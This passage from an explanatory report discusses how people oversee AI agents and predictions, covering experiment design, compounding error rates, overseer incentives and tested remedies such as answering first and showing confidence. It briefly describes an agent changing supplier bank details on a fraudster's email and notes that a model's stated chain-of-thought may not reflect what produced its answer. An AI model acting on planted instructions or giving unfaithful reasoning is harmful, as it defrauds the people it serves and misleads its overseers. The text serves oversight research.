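The experiments so far ask people to judge one output at a time. An AI agent, which carries out a series of actions towards a goal, is harder to oversee. Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. It reads an invoice, finds the supplier's record, changes the bank details because of an email from a fraudster, matches the amount to an order and prepares the payment. An employee who approves the payment sees the right supplier, the right amount and a matching order. The reason the agent gives for the last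 step may even be faithful, because that step was correct given the false bank details.

Much of the older experimental design still works here. Researchers can randomly assign some overseers to see only the list of actions and others to see the agent's reasons as well. They can plant errors, and they still have to count both how often people catch a faulty series of actions and how often they stop a sound one.

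The measures should include when each overseer stepped in and how much money had already gone, since one overseer may notice the changed bank details before the payment and another only after it. Experimenters should also plant errors at different steps. If overseers catch mistakes in the last step but miss earlier ones, they are probably checking the result without checking what led to it.

Asking overseers for their own answer first is much less practical with an agent than with a single prediction. They can estimate one applicant's risk before seeing the AI's figure, but planning 20 actions themselves would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Intervening also changes what the agent does next, so if one participant corrects it at step three and another doesn't, they are no longer judging the same case. Researchers can avoid this with recordings, in which participants mark where they would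 stop the agent but the actions on the screen don't change, though participants then never see how the agent responds to a correction.

Small error rates add up over a series. If each action is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a series of 20 is free of errors with probability

0.99²⁰ = 82%

An experiment would need a lot of reviewing time. Detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 40% to 50% requires about 384 errors in each group. If one series in ten contains an error and each series takes five minutes to review, each group would have to review about 3,840 series, which would take about 320 hours.

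The agent's stated reasoning can't simply replace this checking. Language models often write out steps before an answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought, but these steps may also not reflect what produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes work on whether existing measures of the steps' faithfulness are reliable.

Overseers also need a reason to keep looking. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI can make it more expensive to motivate the people who oversee it. A simple calculation shows why. If a check costs an overseer effort worth 50p and her only reward is a bonus for each error she finds, the bonus has to be at least

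50p ÷ chance of an error

That is £5 if one case in ten is faulty and £500 if one in a thousand is. An employer could instead pay for the checking itself, but would then need to know whether the checker had done it properly. The employer could test this by planting occasional errors in real work, provided someone can stop them before they do damage.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One common proposal is to make reviewers answer before they see the AI's advice. All of He and colleagues' participants did this, but it was not enough to stop the GPT-4 group from accepting about 93% of the wrong predictions. The experiment can't show whether answering first helped, because no group saw the advice first. Fogliato and colleagues' veterinary radiologists relied less on the AI when they answered first, but they also followed less of its correct advice.

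Answering first is one example of a "cognitive forcing function", a step in the software that makes people think before they can take the advice. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite, such steps reduced over-reliance. Liu and colleagues warn that these steps also add effort and can cause under-reliance. A bank could limit the effort by using them only for large loans or unusual payments.

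Another proposal is to show the reviewer evidence for and against each decision instead of a case for one side. The steered chat in He and colleagues' experiment drew on this idea and did not significantly change trust or reliance compared with the ordinary chat. But it was a weak version, because it told participants how the features they had chosen figured in the AI's reasoning without setting out a case against the prediction. A stronger test would show the best arguments for approving and for rejecting an applicant side by side. The team that ran the screening experiment proposes something similar, according to Okoone, but has not tested it. A language model can write a fluent case for either side even when one has almost nothing in its favour, so a test would need to count the good recommendations people abandoned as well as the bad ones they caught.

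Displaying the AI's uncertainty could help people focus on the cases that need attention, but only if the AI is unsure when it is wrong. He and colleagues chose their ten applications partly by the model's confidence, and the model was highly confident in two of its three mistakes. Showing participants that confidence would have alerted them to one error and made the other two look safer. Cau and Spano's participants did see the model's confidence, and they mostly followed a mistaken approval made with high confidence.

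The confidence a language model expresses in words may be an even poorer guide. Liu and colleagues note that poor calibration makes expressions of uncertainty less effective as a remedy. Before showing reviewers the model's stated confidence, a bank could compare it with the outcomes of past cases. If the model is right in only 70% of the cases where its stated confidence is 90%, the figure will mislead reviewers about the cases they are most likely to approve with little scrutiny.

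Reviewers may also rely less on wrong advice if they learn beforehand where the AI fails. In a 2022 experiment by Chiang and Yin, cited by He and colleagues, a tutorial on an AI's limitations reduced over-reliance. Such training is harder to design for a language model because its mistakes may not follow a teachable pattern.
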